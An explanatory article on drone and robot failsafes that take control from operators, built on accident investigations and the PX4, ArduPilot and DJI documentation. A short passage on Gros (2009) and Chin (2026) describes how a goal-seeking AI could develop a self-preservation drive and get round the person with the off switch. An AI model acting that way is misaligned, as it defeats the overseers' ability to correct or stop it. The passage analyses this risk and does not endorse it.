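# Safety routines in drones and robots that override the operator

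## What these routines are and how they take control

A failsafe is a preset action that a machine takes by itself when it detects a fault or a limit. Many drones and robots have failsafes that take control from the operator when the battery runs low, an obstacle comes near, a part overheats or the radio link fails. The operator is the person commanding the machine, which for a drone means the remote pilot. Many failsafes let the operator take back control, but some do not, and that matters most when the operator would choose a different action.

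On 30 June 2023, a pilot was flying a Mavic 2 Enterprise, a small DJI camera drone, to detect criminal offences. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Quarterly Aviation Report* (2023), his controller showed a low-battery warning when the charge dropped below 30%, a level he had set himself. He was under pressure to finish the job, so he ignored the warning and kept the drone hovering. Moments later the controller reported that the drone had started an automatic return, which he cancelled. The English edition says he was aware that the drone "might" no longer reach its starting point. The Dutch edition, the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid's *Kwartaalrapportage Luchtvaart* (2023), which prevails where the two differ, says he knew it could not and that he would have to land somewhere else.

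The next message, that the battery was critically low, came sooner than the pilot expected. The drone went into a landing mode that he could not override, though he could still move it sideways as it descended. He steered for an alternative landing site but had to turn away because of nearby road traffic. He then flew the drone over several trees to an open field, where the connection failed. The drone was still missing when the Board published its account that November.

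The pilot passed up two chances to bring the drone back. The same organisation had a very similar occurrence with a similar drone on 29 August, so the pilot's lapse alone is a weak explanation. The organisation later advised others to watch for pressure on pilots to keep flying, for example when no full batteries are left, and to consider another landing site before deciding to continue.

### Four grades of override

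The pilot's say over the drone shrank in steps during that flight, and the same steps can describe any machine that overrules its operator.

- A warning. The machine signals a problem and goes on obeying. The 30% message was one.
- An action the operator can cancel. The drone started for home by itself, and the pilot stopped it.
- An action the operator can only steer. The landing went ahead whatever the pilot did, though he still had some influence over where it ended.
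- An action the operator cannot affect. Once the connection failed, nothing the pilot did with the controller could reach the drone.

The last of these can happen by accident, as it did here, or by design. PX4, one of the two main open-source software packages for flying drones, includes an action called flight termination, which deliberately ends the flight. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, it turns off all the controllers and sends preset signals to the motors and other outputs, which can release a parachute. Moving the sticks then has no effect, because the sticks work through the controllers.

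A grade describes what the operator can do at a given moment, so one routine can move between grades. DJI's *Mavic 2 Enterprise Series User Manual* (2019) describes an example. If the drone loses the controller's signal for more than two seconds, it normally starts flying back by itself, and the pilot can't intervene while the signal is missing. If the signal returns within 60 seconds, the drone hovers for ten seconds to wait for a command, and the pilot can cancel the return with a button.

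"Can only steer" can also mean different things. According to the 2019 manual, the user can alter the drone's "orientation" during an automatic landing, which a pilot could easily take to mean the direction the nose points. Elsewhere the manual advises pushing the throttle up and trying to navigate away if a collision threatens. DJI (2025) states much more plainly that the pilot of a drone in the newer Matrice 4 series cannot cancel the landing but can fly the drone horizontally and change how fast it descends. The same passage warns against holding the throttle up, because the drone will crash once the battery is empty. The Board mentions only sideways control in the 2023 case and does not record whether the pilot tried the throttle. A few more seconds of height might have helped over those trees, so the manual's wording matters here.

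### Autopilot, flight mode and home point

The autopilot is the onboard software that flies a drone and runs its failsafes. According to PX4's *Basic Concepts*, it needs at least a gyroscope and an accelerometer to sense rotation and acceleration, a magnetometer as a compass, and a barometer for height. The automatic functions also need a satellite receiver or some other source of position. The autopilot uses these readings to work out where the drone is and how it is moving, and it adjusts the motors many times a second. Even in ordinary manual flight, the pilot's sticks send requests to this software rather than driving the motors directly. PX4 also runs on wheeled rovers, boats and submersibles, where the arrangement is much the same.

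The flight mode determines which commands the autopilot obeys. In a manual mode, the pilot controls the drone's movement with the sticks while the software helps keep it steady. In an autonomous mode such as return or land, the autopilot needs no input from the pilot. Most failsafes take control by changing the mode. The radio may still work perfectly, but the software now interprets the same stick movements differently or ignores them. PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation*, a web page that runs the real failsafe code, has a setting for the "intended mode", the mode the operator has commanded, which the failsafe logic can override.

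Return to home, the action the Dutch pilot cancelled, is an automatic flight back to stored coordinates called the home point. On the Mavic, this is the takeoff location, provided the drone had a strong satellite signal before it left the ground. If the pilot moves during the flight, the drone will still fly to the old spot, which is why DJI lets Matrice 4 pilots update the home point mid-flight. Without a usable position, the drone cannot return.

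### From a reading to a change of mode

A failsafe of this kind has four parts: a reading, a threshold, a delay and a change of mode. The battery routine in ArduPilot, the other main open-source autopilot, shows them clearly. As ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* sets out, the reading is the battery's voltage, the default threshold is 10.5 volts, and the voltage has to stay below it for more than ten seconds. (The routine can also go by the estimated capacity left. How designers arrive at a sensible threshold is a harder matter than these round numbers suggest.)

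If the voltage sags to 10.3 volts during a hard climb and recovers six seconds later, nothing happens. If it stays low for more than ten seconds, a buzzer sounds, the drone's lights flash yellow, and a low-battery message appears on the ground station if there is a data link. The autopilot also switches to the mode the owner chose beforehand. ArduPilot recommends return mode. If the autopilot has no good estimate of its position, the drone lands instead.

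The pilot can take the drone back by moving the mode switch, but the battery failsafe will then not trigger again unless the owner has also set a second, lower threshold with its own action. Without one, the drone will keep flying until the pilot lands it or the battery gives out. If the second threshold is set to land the drone, the sequence is much like the Mavic's, except that the ArduPilot pilot can switch out of the landing too. Preventing Mavic pilots from cancelling the landing was therefore DJI's design choice rather than a technical necessity.

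Delays in these routines serve two purposes. ArduPilot's ten-second delay comes before the failsafe triggers, so that a brief dip in the reading doesn't set it off. Other delays come after the trigger and give the operator time to respond. For most failsafes, PX4 by default first holds the vehicle in place (a fixed-wing aircraft circles) for a set number of seconds so that the user can notice and intervene, normally by switching modes. Moving the sticks during this hold does not cancel anything, which may surprise a pilot whose first instinct is to grab them. The Mavic's low-battery return likewise gives the pilot ten seconds to respond. If he does nothing, the drone goes home, whether he agrees with the return or is distracted.

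Delays can also do harm. When a PX4 drone loses its manual control signal, it keeps following the last known stick position until a timeout expires, even if the pilot was holding the stick full forward. PX4 therefore advises a short timeout for detecting the loss, but allows for a longer wait in hold afterwards on long-range flights, where the signal may drop out and come back.

An override can continue after the fault that triggered it has ended. According to ArduPilot's *Failsafe*, after a radio or battery failsafe changes the vehicle's mode, the vehicle stays in the new mode until the pilot changes it directly. A pilot whose radio link has recovered may therefore have a working controller while the drone is still flying itself home.

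### What a routine protects

A safety routine may protect bystanders, a single component, or the whole machine, or it may enforce a rule. Its purpose bears on how far the operator should be able to overrule it. An owner who risks an expensive drone to finish a job is mostly risking their own property, but people standing underneath have not agreed to be put at risk.

Compliance is the least obvious of the four, because the machine may be working properly. PX4 has an optional flight time limit that sends the drone home even with plenty of charge left, for use where regulations require a flight to end after a set period. Another PX4 option can make a drone land when the module that broadcasts its identity stops working, although the drone flies just as well without it.

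Researchers turned their attention to protecting the robot itself fairly late. *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats* (2017) objects that earlier work on robot safety, such as the standards for robots that work alongside humans, had focused on people and their property. It argues that robots and their loads are valuable property too, so robots should be able to respond to threats such as theft and vandalism. That is reasonable, but a heavy delivery robot speeding away from a thief could injure people nearby, so a designer who adds such a routine has to decide whether protecting the robot or protecting people takes priority.

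Protecting a drone's battery can conflict with protecting the drone and the people below it. Draining a lithium battery too far damages it, so the Matrice 4's battery automatically stops discharging when the drone is idle and the charge gets too low. DJI leaves this protection off during flight, when cutting power to the motors would make the drone fall.

Some protective functions are not failsafes in the sense used here. An emergency stop, for example, does not count because a person triggers it, whereas the robot's own safety system triggers a protective stop.

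### A fixed rule is not a drive to survive

A simple routine brought the Mavic down. According to DJI, the drone lands automatically when its remaining charge is only enough to descend from its current height. The rule does not account for road traffic or trees, so the pilot had to do so himself. This is probably the best argument for letting an operator steer a landing that he cannot cancel.

Gros (2009), in *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems*, describes a survival instinct in technical terms as the task of keeping certain "survival variables" within a given range. For an animal these include blood sugar and blood pressure, and for a robot the classic one is the state of the battery. A simple system follows a response its designer has preset, such as looking for a socket when the charge is low. A more sophisticated system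 is given only the target and has to learn how to reach it. It receives a positive signal when an action improves its chances of survival and a negative one when an action worsens them, and it becomes more or less likely to repeat the action accordingly.

A drive for self-preservation can also arise without anyone programming in survival as a goal. Chin (2026) sets out the argument, which writers on artificial intelligence call instrumental convergence, in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. A system that has been switched off makes no further progress on its task, so a capable system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay on. Nobody needs to choose its methods for staying on either, and these could in principle include getting round the person with the off switch, if that person is an obstacle to its goal.

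The drone over the Dutch field, by contrast, only followed rules that DJI's engineers had written, which let the pilot cancel the return but not the landing. It had no stake in either outcome and no other methods to try. A drone with a drive to keep its battery from running flat might have found several, such as heading home long before any warning or continuing home after the pilot had told it to stop.

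Complicated software does not by itself turn a routine into a drive. The Matrice 4 chooses its means in a small way, because it plans its own route home, taking account of wind and obstacles, but people set the trigger and the destination. Gros makes a similar point about robots that play football. They run elaborate calculations on the ball and the other players, but never on whether to do something other than play, and they continue until the match ends or the battery dies.

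The two kinds of system also fail differently. A fixed routine fails because a reading is false, a threshold or delay is badly chosen, or the preset action does not suit the machine's location. An investigator can check each of these against the manual and the flight log. A drive may fail because of a method that no designer wrote down, so there may be no manual entry to check it against.

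## Deciding when a low battery should take control

A low-battery failsafe must act while the battery can still power the drone's next action. Flying home usually takes far more energy than landing on the spot, so the right moment depends on the action as well as the battery. The simpler trigger acts when the charge or voltage falls to a fixed level. A distance-aware trigger compares the remaining flight time with the time the drone needs to get back.

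### Fixed levels of charge or voltage

PX4 acts at three levels of the state of charge, which is the estimated share of the battery's energy that remains. PX4's *Parameter Reference* lists defaults of 15% for the warning level, 7% for failsafe and 5% for emergency. With PX4's recommended action, the drone starts for home at 7% and lands wherever it is at 5%. An owner whose drone carries a parachute can choose flight termination at 5% instead, since a parachute works even when the motors have no power. By default, PX4 also prevents the motors from starting below 7%. A pilot can therefore take off at 8%, but the drone will turn back almost at once.

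In ArduPilot, the owner can define each of the two thresholds by voltage, remaining capacity or both. ArduPilot suggests setting the first capacity threshold at 20% of a full battery, for example 1,000 milliamp-hours (mAh) for a 5,000 mAh battery. The owner can also change the ten-second delay on the voltage trigger, or have the autopilot correct the voltage reading for the drop that a heavy load causes.

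ArduPilot's default voltage failsafe threshold of 10.5 volts suits a three-cell lithium battery. According to PX4, a lithium cell's voltage drops steeply at about 3.5 volts, which is 10.5 volts for three cells in series. On a six-cell battery, the same threshold is 1.75 volts per cell, and the drone would crash long before reaching it. The failsafe therefore doesn't work if an owner fits a battery with more cells and keeps the default.

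Voltage is measured directly, but it is a poor guide to how many minutes remain because it sags when the motors work hard and falls unevenly as the battery empties. The state of charge is steadier and easier to read, but it is calculated, and it can be badly wrong without any obvious sign of error.

### Comparing the battery with the trip home

A fixed level takes no account of distance. Seven percent is plenty for a drone hovering over its home point and useless for one that is 3 km away. PX4's distance-aware trigger starts the return when

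remaining flight time ≤ 1.1 × time to return + 100 seconds

The factor of 1.1 allows for errors that grow with the length of the trip, and the 100 seconds is a fixed reserve. Owners can change both. PX4 estimates the return time for the path the drone would take, including any climb, the descent and the landing. If PX4 measures the battery itself, it calculates the remaining flight time from the battery's state of charge, capacity and average current. It assumes an average of 15 amps at first and updates it in flight. Once the return has started, PX4 does not cancel it even if the estimate improves.

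In this example, a drone has a 6,250 mAh battery, which lasts 25 minutes, or 1,500 seconds, at 15 amps. The drone is 3,000 m from home and 60 m up, which is PX4's default return height, so it does not need to climb. It cruises at 10 m/s through the air and descends at 1.5 m/s. A 5 m/s headwind cuts its ground speed to 5 m/s.

| | Still air | 5 m/s headwind |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise home | 3,000 ÷ 10 = 300 s | 3,000 ÷ 5 = 600 s |
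| Descent | 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 s | 40 s |
| Time to return | 340 s | 640 s |
| With factor and margin | 1.1 × 340 + 100 = 474 s | 1.1 × 640 + 100 = 804 s |
| Charge at which the return starts | 31.6% | 53.6% |
| Distance covered if the return starts at 15% | 1,850 m | 925 m |

The last row assumes that the drone keeps 40 of its 225 remaining seconds for the descent. It would land 1,150 m short of home in still air and 2,075 m short in the wind. The result would be worse with PX4's own levels, because PX4 only issues a warning at 15%. If the drone turns for home at 7% and lands at 5%, it has 30 seconds to travel, enough to fly 300 m in still air.

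But within about 740 m of home in still air, the distance-aware trigger lets the drone keep working below 15% battery. At 60 m directly above the home point, the return would start at 9.6%.

A pilot could easily mistake the headwind case for a malfunction. The same wind pushes the drone outwards at 15 m/s, so it arrives after 200 seconds with about 87% of its charge. It then turns back with more than half the battery left. *Early RTH due to low battery*, a help page from the mapping-drone maker Wingtra, explains that the return starts at a higher charge when the drone is farther away, and it advises moving the home point closer to the area being mapped. This is good advice because it shortens the trip without reducing the battery reserve.

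A rule based on time can still underestimate how much battery a flight in wind will use. PX4's *Release 1.12*, which introduced the trigger, lists wind speed and the direction of the destination among the factors it takes into account. But a multicopter can hold its ground speed by leaning harder into the wind. The trip then takes no longer but uses more current, which the average from earlier in the flight may not reflect. *Thoughts on distance altitude based intelligent battery failsafe*, a proposal on ArduPilot's forum, would count milliamp-hours instead of seconds, with separate figures for climbing, cruising and descending. It would use a fixed capacity threshold whenever the drone lacked a good position or a home point. The drawback is that each owner would have to supply the consumption figures.

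Battery aging can also make the reserve smaller than estimated. In still air, the drone in the example should land with 134 seconds of flight left, about 9% of the battery. But if the battery has lost 10% of its capacity with age, and the drone estimates the remaining charge only by subtracting the charge used from the original capacity, it would overestimate its remaining flight time by 150 seconds. It would reach home, start down and lose power about 24 m above the ground.

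### When the distance-aware trigger never fires

PX4's trigger depends on several pieces of information, and if one is missing it does nothing. The pilot gets no warning that the protection is absent. This happens when:

- The owner has not entered the capacity of a battery that PX4 measures itself.
- A battery connected through DroneCAN, a data link between drone components, sends only the basic battery message. (For some other DroneCAN batteries, the owner has to change a setting and enter the capacity.)
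- A battery that reports over MAVLink, a common drone messaging protocol, leaves the field for remaining time empty.
- The drone has no valid home position or no global position estimate.
- A valid mission is loaded and the owner has chosen one of two return types that can follow the mission's path. PX4 does not estimate how long that path would take.

The missing battery capacity is the most worrying of these because the capacity is unset by default. An owner can select the recommended battery action, which has "distance-aware return" in its name, and still be protected only by the fixed levels. In the worked example, the drone would then turn back at 7% instead of 31.6%. A message before takeoff would be easy to add. PX4's *RtlTimeEstimate (UORB message)* shows that the software already attaches a validity flag to its estimate of the return time, though that flag alone would not reveal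 a missing battery capacity.

Two otherwise identical drones with the same battery action can also turn back at very different moments if they run different software versions. According to PX4's notes for version 1.18, the recommended battery action included the distance-aware return from version 1.12 to 1.16, as long as the other settings were at their defaults. Version 1.17 disabled the return by default, and 1.18 restored it. Version 1.18 also removed the separate setting for the return without carrying over its value, so owners who want the return to stay off have to select a new option.

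### When the charge reading is wrong

DJI's Matrice 210, a quadcopter weighing up to 6.14 kg with two batteries, had accidents from errors in both directions. On 20 December 2017, a pilot in Jersey was bringing one down from a training flight with 12 minutes of flight time remaining on the display. At 84 m, a low-voltage warning appeared and all four motors stopped. The warning cleared after about a second and the motors restarted, but the pilot could not stop the fall and the drone hit a field at speed.

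*DJI Matrice 210* (2018), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, says the drone's main controller had measured 23.4 volts, which was enough to keep flying, compared with 26.3 for full batteries. One battery showed a constant 22.6 volts throughout the flight while also indicating a high current. DJI could not explain that reading. It did know of a firmware fault that made the drone ignore the true battery level, treat it as too low and cut the motors, and it issued an update.

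The next year's accidents happened because batteries showed more charge than they held. On 4 September 2018, an emergency service was flying a Matrice 210 at Tilbury Docks in Essex on new batteries that showed a full charge. Six and a half minutes into the flight, the pilot saw a battery error and pressed the return button, but the drone did not appear to respond. A few seconds later the motors stopped and the drone fell 20 m onto a road inside a cordoned-off area.

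The recorded data in the AAIB's *DJI Matrice 210* (2019) show that both batteries started the flight at 22.5 volts, with a displayed charge of 100%. Nine seconds before the end, they had fallen to about 18 volts but still showed 77%. The drone detected the low voltage at that point and began an automatic landing three seconds later, with six seconds left. The AAIB (2019) also reports that another Matrice with overstated charge began an automatic landing at Keith in Aberdeenshire on 18 July and lost power 17 seconds later at 25 m. The AAIB linked four British accidents that year to the same error, and DJI knew of a handful of similar cases worldwide.

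These batteries calculate their charge by adding up the current that flows in and out. A battery in storage can generate a tiny voltage that the calculation treats as incoming current. While the battery sits at a retailer for a long time, this "ghost" current adds up to charge that does not exist. When the owner charges the battery, charging stops once the count reaches 100%, before the battery is full. A correction based on the battery's resting voltage would have removed the error, but the battery manufacturer had turned it off by default. DJI knew this but left the correction off because it expected the ghost current to be small.

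DJI's first fix, in August 2018, was meant to turn the correction on but did not work on every battery. The batteries at Tilbury already had that version installed. A second version in November forced the correction on. DJI also gave the drone's flight controller its own estimate of the charge, which the drone compares with the battery's figure at the points where a return or landing would trigger. If the two differ by more than 10%, the drone returns or lands. A further update in December made the controller's estimate more accurate.

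Owners had to update every set of batteries separately, which the user manual did not explain. Meanwhile the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, suspended some operators' permissions in late October. It lifted part of the suspension in November and made the remaining limits depend on whether an operator had installed the updates.

At Tilbury, the Matrice monitored voltage as a backup to its charge reading. The backup failed because DJI had set the voltage threshold so low that the batteries could not power the landing that followed. ArduPilot's default delay of ten seconds would have outlasted the nine seconds available, so a delay like that needs a threshold high enough to leave time to land afterwards.

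A distance-aware trigger would not have saved the drone either, because it relies on the same state-of-charge reading. At 77%, the 25-minute battery in the worked example would appear to have more than 19 minutes left. Comparing the reported charge with the voltage before takeoff would probably have exposed the fault, since a battery at 22.5 volts was far from full.

### The Phantom 4 at Worcester

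A false charge reading is easier to correct than an unexplained failure. On 17 June 2018, a pilot was surveying a built-up area of Worcester with a Phantom 4 Pro, a smaller DJI drone. According to the AAIB's *DJI Phantom 4* (2019), the drone took off with 51% charge and an estimated 13 minutes 17 seconds of flight time. A few minutes later, the mode shown on the controller changed from "gps" to "landing" without any input from the pilot.

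The drone hovered instead of landing, and it did not respond when the pilot tried to change mode and to send it home. The pilot restarted the app and then swapped the monitor for another device, but neither had any effect. About six and a half minutes into the flight, with 11% charge showing, the drone began to descend. It struck the side of a building and fell 30 feet onto a flat roof.

DJI concluded that the drone had made a "critical low battery landing". That fits the descent, because the critical warning comes at about 10%, but it does not explain why the controller announced a landing several minutes earlier or why the drone stopped following commands. The pilot reported receiving no low-battery warning. DJI said the accident was unrelated to the Matrice battery fault, and the pilot later used the same battery in another drone without trouble. The AAIB could not establish a cause.

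The displayed flight time is also odd because it fell by almost ten and a half minutes, from 13 minutes 17 seconds to 2 minutes 51 seconds, during a flight that had lasted about six and a half minutes. Either the drone was using far more power than estimated or one of the readings was unreliable. The AAIB does not discuss this discrepancy, which is not enough to establish what happened. But the discrepancy does suggest that a pilot should watch how quickly the estimate falls as well as the number itself.

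### The Alta X at Henley

On 29 June 2022, a low-voltage warning came too late for a pilot filming the Henley Royal Regatta at Henley-on-Thames. He was flying an Alta X, a large camera drone made by Freefly Systems that weighed 28 kg with its camera. The AAIB's *Freefly Systems Inc. Alta X* (2023) explains that Freefly set the warning at 44 volts and told pilots to land as soon as possible when it appeared. The pilot had lowered the threshold to 42 volts based on his experience with the drone.

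The pilot had planned to change the batteries after every third flight, but this was the sixth flight on the same set. He could not recall checking the voltage before takeoff. Freefly recommended starting above 48 volts, but he considered a lower voltage acceptable for short flights. The camera operator and the observer could not help much because he had not told them what voltage was acceptable.

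The warning came when the drone was about 250 m up-river from its landing pontoon. The pilot flew it straight back, and it was almost overhead, about 50 m up, when it stopped responding. It fell almost in free fall onto a boat with six people aboard, and one of its batteries came to rest between two passengers. Nobody was hurt. The AAIB estimated the impact energy at 13,700 joules, while research by Australia's aviation safety authority puts the threshold for severe injury from a blow to the head at 120 joules.

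The AAIB concluded that the pilot might have landed safely if the warning had been set at 44 volts. That seems right, though the worn-down batteries and the missed check mattered at least as much. His confidence in a lower setting had some basis. Freefly knew of operators who flew the drone without a payload for about 15 minutes after the voltage had fallen to 44. But Freefly had chosen that figure for a drone near its maximum weight, so it left extra margin for a lighter one. The pilot's drone weighed 28 kg, which gave him much less margin than those operators had.

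Some manufacturers don't allow this kind of adjustment. *Supported MAVLink Parameters*, from the American drone maker Skydio, lists the same 15%, 7% and 5% levels as PX4 but marks them read-only. This would have prevented the change at Henley, but it would also prevent an owner from raising the levels for an old battery or a heavy load. Letting owners raise a threshold but not lower it below the manufacturer's figure seems a better compromise, provided that figure suits the heaviest load.

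### Too early or too late

A drone that returns too early mostly loses flight time. In the still-air example, leaving at 31.6% instead of 15% gives up about four minutes of work. If the drone leaves too late, it crashes and may injure somebody. If an early return wastes £5 of work and a crash costs £5,000, returning early breaks even when it prevents one crash in a thousand flights, before counting any injuries. These prices are invented, but for most commercial drones a crash probably does cost far more than an early return, which is a reason to keep a generous reserve.

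A cautious battery threshold can backfire when pilots stop taking it seriously. The Dutch police drone's pilot ignored a warning at 30% and then cancelled the return, and the Alta X pilot lowered his warning level. A threshold set for the heaviest load and the longest trip will seem like a false alarm on most flights, and pilots who have safely flown past it many times will expect to do so again. This is a good reason to use distance-aware triggers and to adjust voltage thresholds to the drone's weight. Both methods require a large reserve only when the flight needs one, which makes it easier for pilots to believe that an early return is necessary.

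The harm done by acting early also depends on the action. A needless return wastes a few minutes, but the needless motor cut in Jersey destroyed any chance of a safe landing, as an empty battery would have. A needless landing is more dangerous than a return and less dangerous than a motor cut. CHIRP, a British charity that collects confidential safety reports, describes a drone whose indicated charge dropped unexpectedly fast. It landed itself and struck a construction worker. A designer should therefore require better evidence for a landing than for a return, and much better evidence for stopping the motors.

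DJI's 10% cross-check shows how hard that is to apply. When the two estimates disagree, the drone can't determine which is right, and waiting for more evidence may use up the energy it needs to land. If the ground below is clear, it is reasonable to risk landing with a healthy battery to avoid a repeat of what happened at Tilbury, but landing on a busy road could cause an accident.

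## Choosing what the drone does: hold, return, land or end the flight

Each action a drone can take when a failsafe triggers works only under certain conditions. PX4 ranks its actions from least to most severe: warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight. If two failsafes trigger together, the drone takes the more severe action. For example, a drone set to return when it loses manual control and to land when it loses its ground station will land if it loses both.

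The ranking reflects how much of the flight the drone gives up, not how dangerous each action is. Holding position in too much wind can end in a crash, while landing in an empty field is harmless. The owner usually has to choose the action before takeoff, without knowing what will be below the drone when the failsafe triggers.

### Holding position

A hold gives the pilot time to think. The drone must be able to determine its position and have enough power to stay there, and holding uses up battery. CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 14* (2025) includes a case where holding worked well. A DJI Mavic 4 Pro was flying an automatic route of 87 waypoints when the app froze, and the drone stopped where it was. The pilot could not change modes, but the return button on the controller still worked and the drone flew home.

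A hold failed on a much larger scale on 14 July 2023, when a pilot launched 500 small drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Docklands, Melbourne. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the wind exceeded the drones' limit of 8 m/s shortly after launch and reached 18.5 m/s as the swarm moved out over the water. Drones drifted out of position and hit each other.

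The pilot first tried to order a hold without selecting any drones, so the command failed. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone that was still connected. About 40 seconds after that, the ground station began to lose contact with almost 400 of them. In all, 427 drones ended up in the harbour, and divers recovered 236.

When contact dropped, most of the drones were still in the hold mode that the pilot had commanded, according to the recorded data in the ATSB's report. Some were trying to return, and others, mainly those with critical errors, were landing where they were. Damoda, the manufacturer, found that drones had run their motors at full throttle and tilted by as much as 53° without producing enough lift, so they sank while still in hold mode. The recorded data point to a different explanation from the one in the report's summary, which attributes most of the losses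 to failsafe modes that made the drones descend.

Automatic landing therefore probably accounts for a minority of the losses. Damoda had an interest in blaming the wind, but the ground station's wind readings support its account. The evidence is incomplete because the flight logs came only from drones that had stayed out of the water, and the ground station could not record what the others did after losing contact with them.

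Another command would probably not have saved the swarm at that point. The drones had no sensors for avoiding each other and flew as little as 1.5 m apart, so sending them all home together would probably have caused many more collisions. Landing would have put them in the harbour anyway. The best opportunity to save them came earlier, when the swarm was still above its launch area and the pilot's screen already showed too much wind. Neither pilot knew that the software displayed the wind speed, and the software gave no alert. An automatic check at that stage would have been more useful than any failsafe over the water. The show's operator has since added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue.

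### Returning home

A return needs a valid home point and a clear path. If the drone is below its preset return height, it normally climbs first. Climbing helps it clear obstacles on the way home but can send it into something directly overhead.

On 26 November 2024, a Mavic 3 Enterprise was on an automatic mapping flight in Elmbridge, Surrey, when the pilot pressed the return button. According to CHIRP's reading of the flight logs, the drone then seems to have hit something in the air. CHIRP suspects it hit a cable between two pylons while climbing to its return height.

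The short official entry, which CHIRP reprints, gives a different order of events, in which the drone first behaved erratically and then ignored the return command, and the pilot guided it over a field, where it came down. The AAIB (2025) warns that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of such entries, which rest largely on pilots' reports. A strike during the climb is therefore a plausible reading of the logs but not an established cause. The pilot started this return, but the drone would have made the same climb in a failsafe return.

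Obstacle sensors may not prevent collisions with cables. On 20 May 2026 a DJI Mini 5 hit a high-voltage line in Sutton, London, while its pilot was relying on automatic obstacle avoidance. The AAIB (2026) notes that DJI did not design the system to detect power lines. CHIRP advises pilots to measure the exact height of nearby lines above the takeoff point before a mapping flight and to stay well clear of them. The measurement helps pilots choose a return height, but a drone that starts its climb underneath a cable can still hit it, so the simplest protection is a route that never passes below one.

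A returning drone also needs enough speed to make progress against the wind. In 2020, police in Poole, England, were flying a Matrice 210 at 400 feet, about 500 m downwind of the pilot. CHIRP's *AAIB-27040 accident report extract* explains that one of its two batteries had disconnected shortly after takeoff, probably because the pilot had not pushed it fully into place. The drone detected a large drop in total battery capacity and limited its tilt to about 15°, 10° less than normal, which also reduced its top speed.

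The wind was mostly between 25 and 35 mph. At its normal top speed of 35.8 or 38 mph, the drone could have made progress towards home at least part of the time, but with the tilt limit it drifted away. The pilot pressed the return button several times, and the return eventually seemed to start, but the drone came no closer. He then switched to sport mode, expecting it to reach 51 mph. The switch cancelled the return, and the tilt limit applied in sport mode too. Both controllers then lost contact.

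The tilt limit was presumably there to avoid straining a weak battery, and it made the return useless. DJI's manual did not mention the limit, so the police could not have planned for it. A designer who adds a limit like this should check that the drone can still get home with it in force. A return routine could also check whether the drone is getting closer to home. If it isn't, landing early, while the pilot can still see and steer the drone, is probably better than flying towards home until the battery runs down.

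### Landing on the spot

The Poole drone eventually landed by itself when its battery fell to 23%. By then it was out of contact, so nobody could steer it away from the houses below. It hit a wall and came to rest on a first-floor balcony, with three of its propeller blades shattered. The AAIB pointed out that the blades could have seriously injured anyone on the balcony.

A pilot may be unable to steer a drone even when the link is working. At Garstang in Lancashire on 5 December 2022, a drone's indicated charge dropped unexpectedly fast, and the drone struck the construction worker mentioned earlier. According to the AAIB's *DJI Mavic 2 Enterprise Zoom* (2023), the reading fell from 95% to 88% during the checks after takeoff, and the pilot carried on because 88% was enough for the planned survey. The drone gave no warning at 30% and went straight to a critically low alert and a landing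 that the pilot could not cancel.

The pilot had limited sideways control at first and tried to reach a clear area. But the drone flew erratically, came close to houses under construction and stopped responding. It struck the worker on the arm, dropped into some cement and fell to the ground. The worker was not injured. The pilot had planned the flight to stay 50 m from uninvolved people, or 30 m during takeoff and landing, but the automatic landing did not account for either distance.

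The battery's own indicator later showed between 50% and 75% charge. The AAIB could not explain the difference or the erratic flight. If the indicator was right, the drone did not need to land. The accident also weakens the case for relying on the pilot to make a forced landing safe, because the pilot's steering is not an independent safeguard if the fault that starts the landing can also interfere with the steering.

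Landing can also be the wrong choice when a return would still work. CHIRP's *Fatigue and Stress (A NASA Report)* reprints the account of a pilot who had finished inspecting a power line with 32% of the battery left. The pilot misjudged which way the drone was facing, flew it in the wrong direction and lost sight of it, then tried to bring it back by watching its distance from home. At 20% battery, the drone began to descend by itself without the pilot realising. The pilot pressed the return button, but the drone kept descending and hit a tree about 1,700 feet (520 m) from the launch point.

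CHIRP's advisory board fairly says that the pilot should have known about the setting, but the setting itself looks like a poor choice, because the drone could probably still have returned when the landing began. If the battery lasted 25 minutes, like the one in the earlier worked example, 20% was five minutes of flight. At 10 m/s, the drone needed 52 seconds to cover the distance home, plus about 80 seconds to descend from 400 feet at 1.5 m/s. This is only a rough check, because the account does not identify the drone or give the wind speed.

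A pilot can judge a landing place in ways that a simple descent routine cannot. In CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 5* (2022), a pilot flying in a park reports that a dog walker came within 2 m of the marked landing pad. The pilot kept the drone airborne, watched the area with a spotter and turned towards a backup site when the battery reached 20%. The walker then moved off, and the pilot landed on the original pad with 16% left. An automatic landing at 20% would have prevented the pilot from making that choice.

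Owners can give the autopilot more places to land. PX4 can use rally points, which are alternative destinations stored in advance. A conventional plane cannot come straight down, so in the battery settings of ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, "land" means flying the nearest landing sequence in the plane's stored mission, if it has one. These options would be useful on a building site or in a town, but the drone still has to be able to reach the place, which at Poole would have meant somewhere downwind.

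Flying over water reduces the risk to people but does not remove it. The ATSB (2026) is investigating a light show at Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026 in which 89 drones crashed into the water and the ground. Cove reported in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling* that six of them came down on boardwalks and a bridge. Neither the cause nor the part that failsafes played is known yet.

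### Ending the flight

Ending the flight stops a drone from going any further, but the drone then falls, glides or comes down on a parachute. Ending the flight is reasonable when the drone can no longer fly safely and whatever reaches the ground is unlikely to hurt anybody.

On 9 May 2019, a Matternet M2 delivery drone was flying back to the University Hospital of Zurich after carrying blood samples for Swiss Post. About a minute after takeoff, it began to vibrate strongly and its speed and tilt began to fluctuate. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB) could not determine the cause but thought a bird strike or earlier propeller damage was most likely.

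Matternet's software, a modified version of ArduPilot, made two parallel estimates of the drone's position and movement from different motion sensors. According to the STSB's *Final Report No. 2390*, the vibration made the two estimates disagree by more than the permitted amount. The software then stopped all four motors and released a parachute. The parachute's line snapped against a sharp edge on the drone, which fell about 100 m into a wood. Children from a forest playgroup and two teachers were about 50 m away. None of them heard the drone's warning signal, and nobody was hurt.

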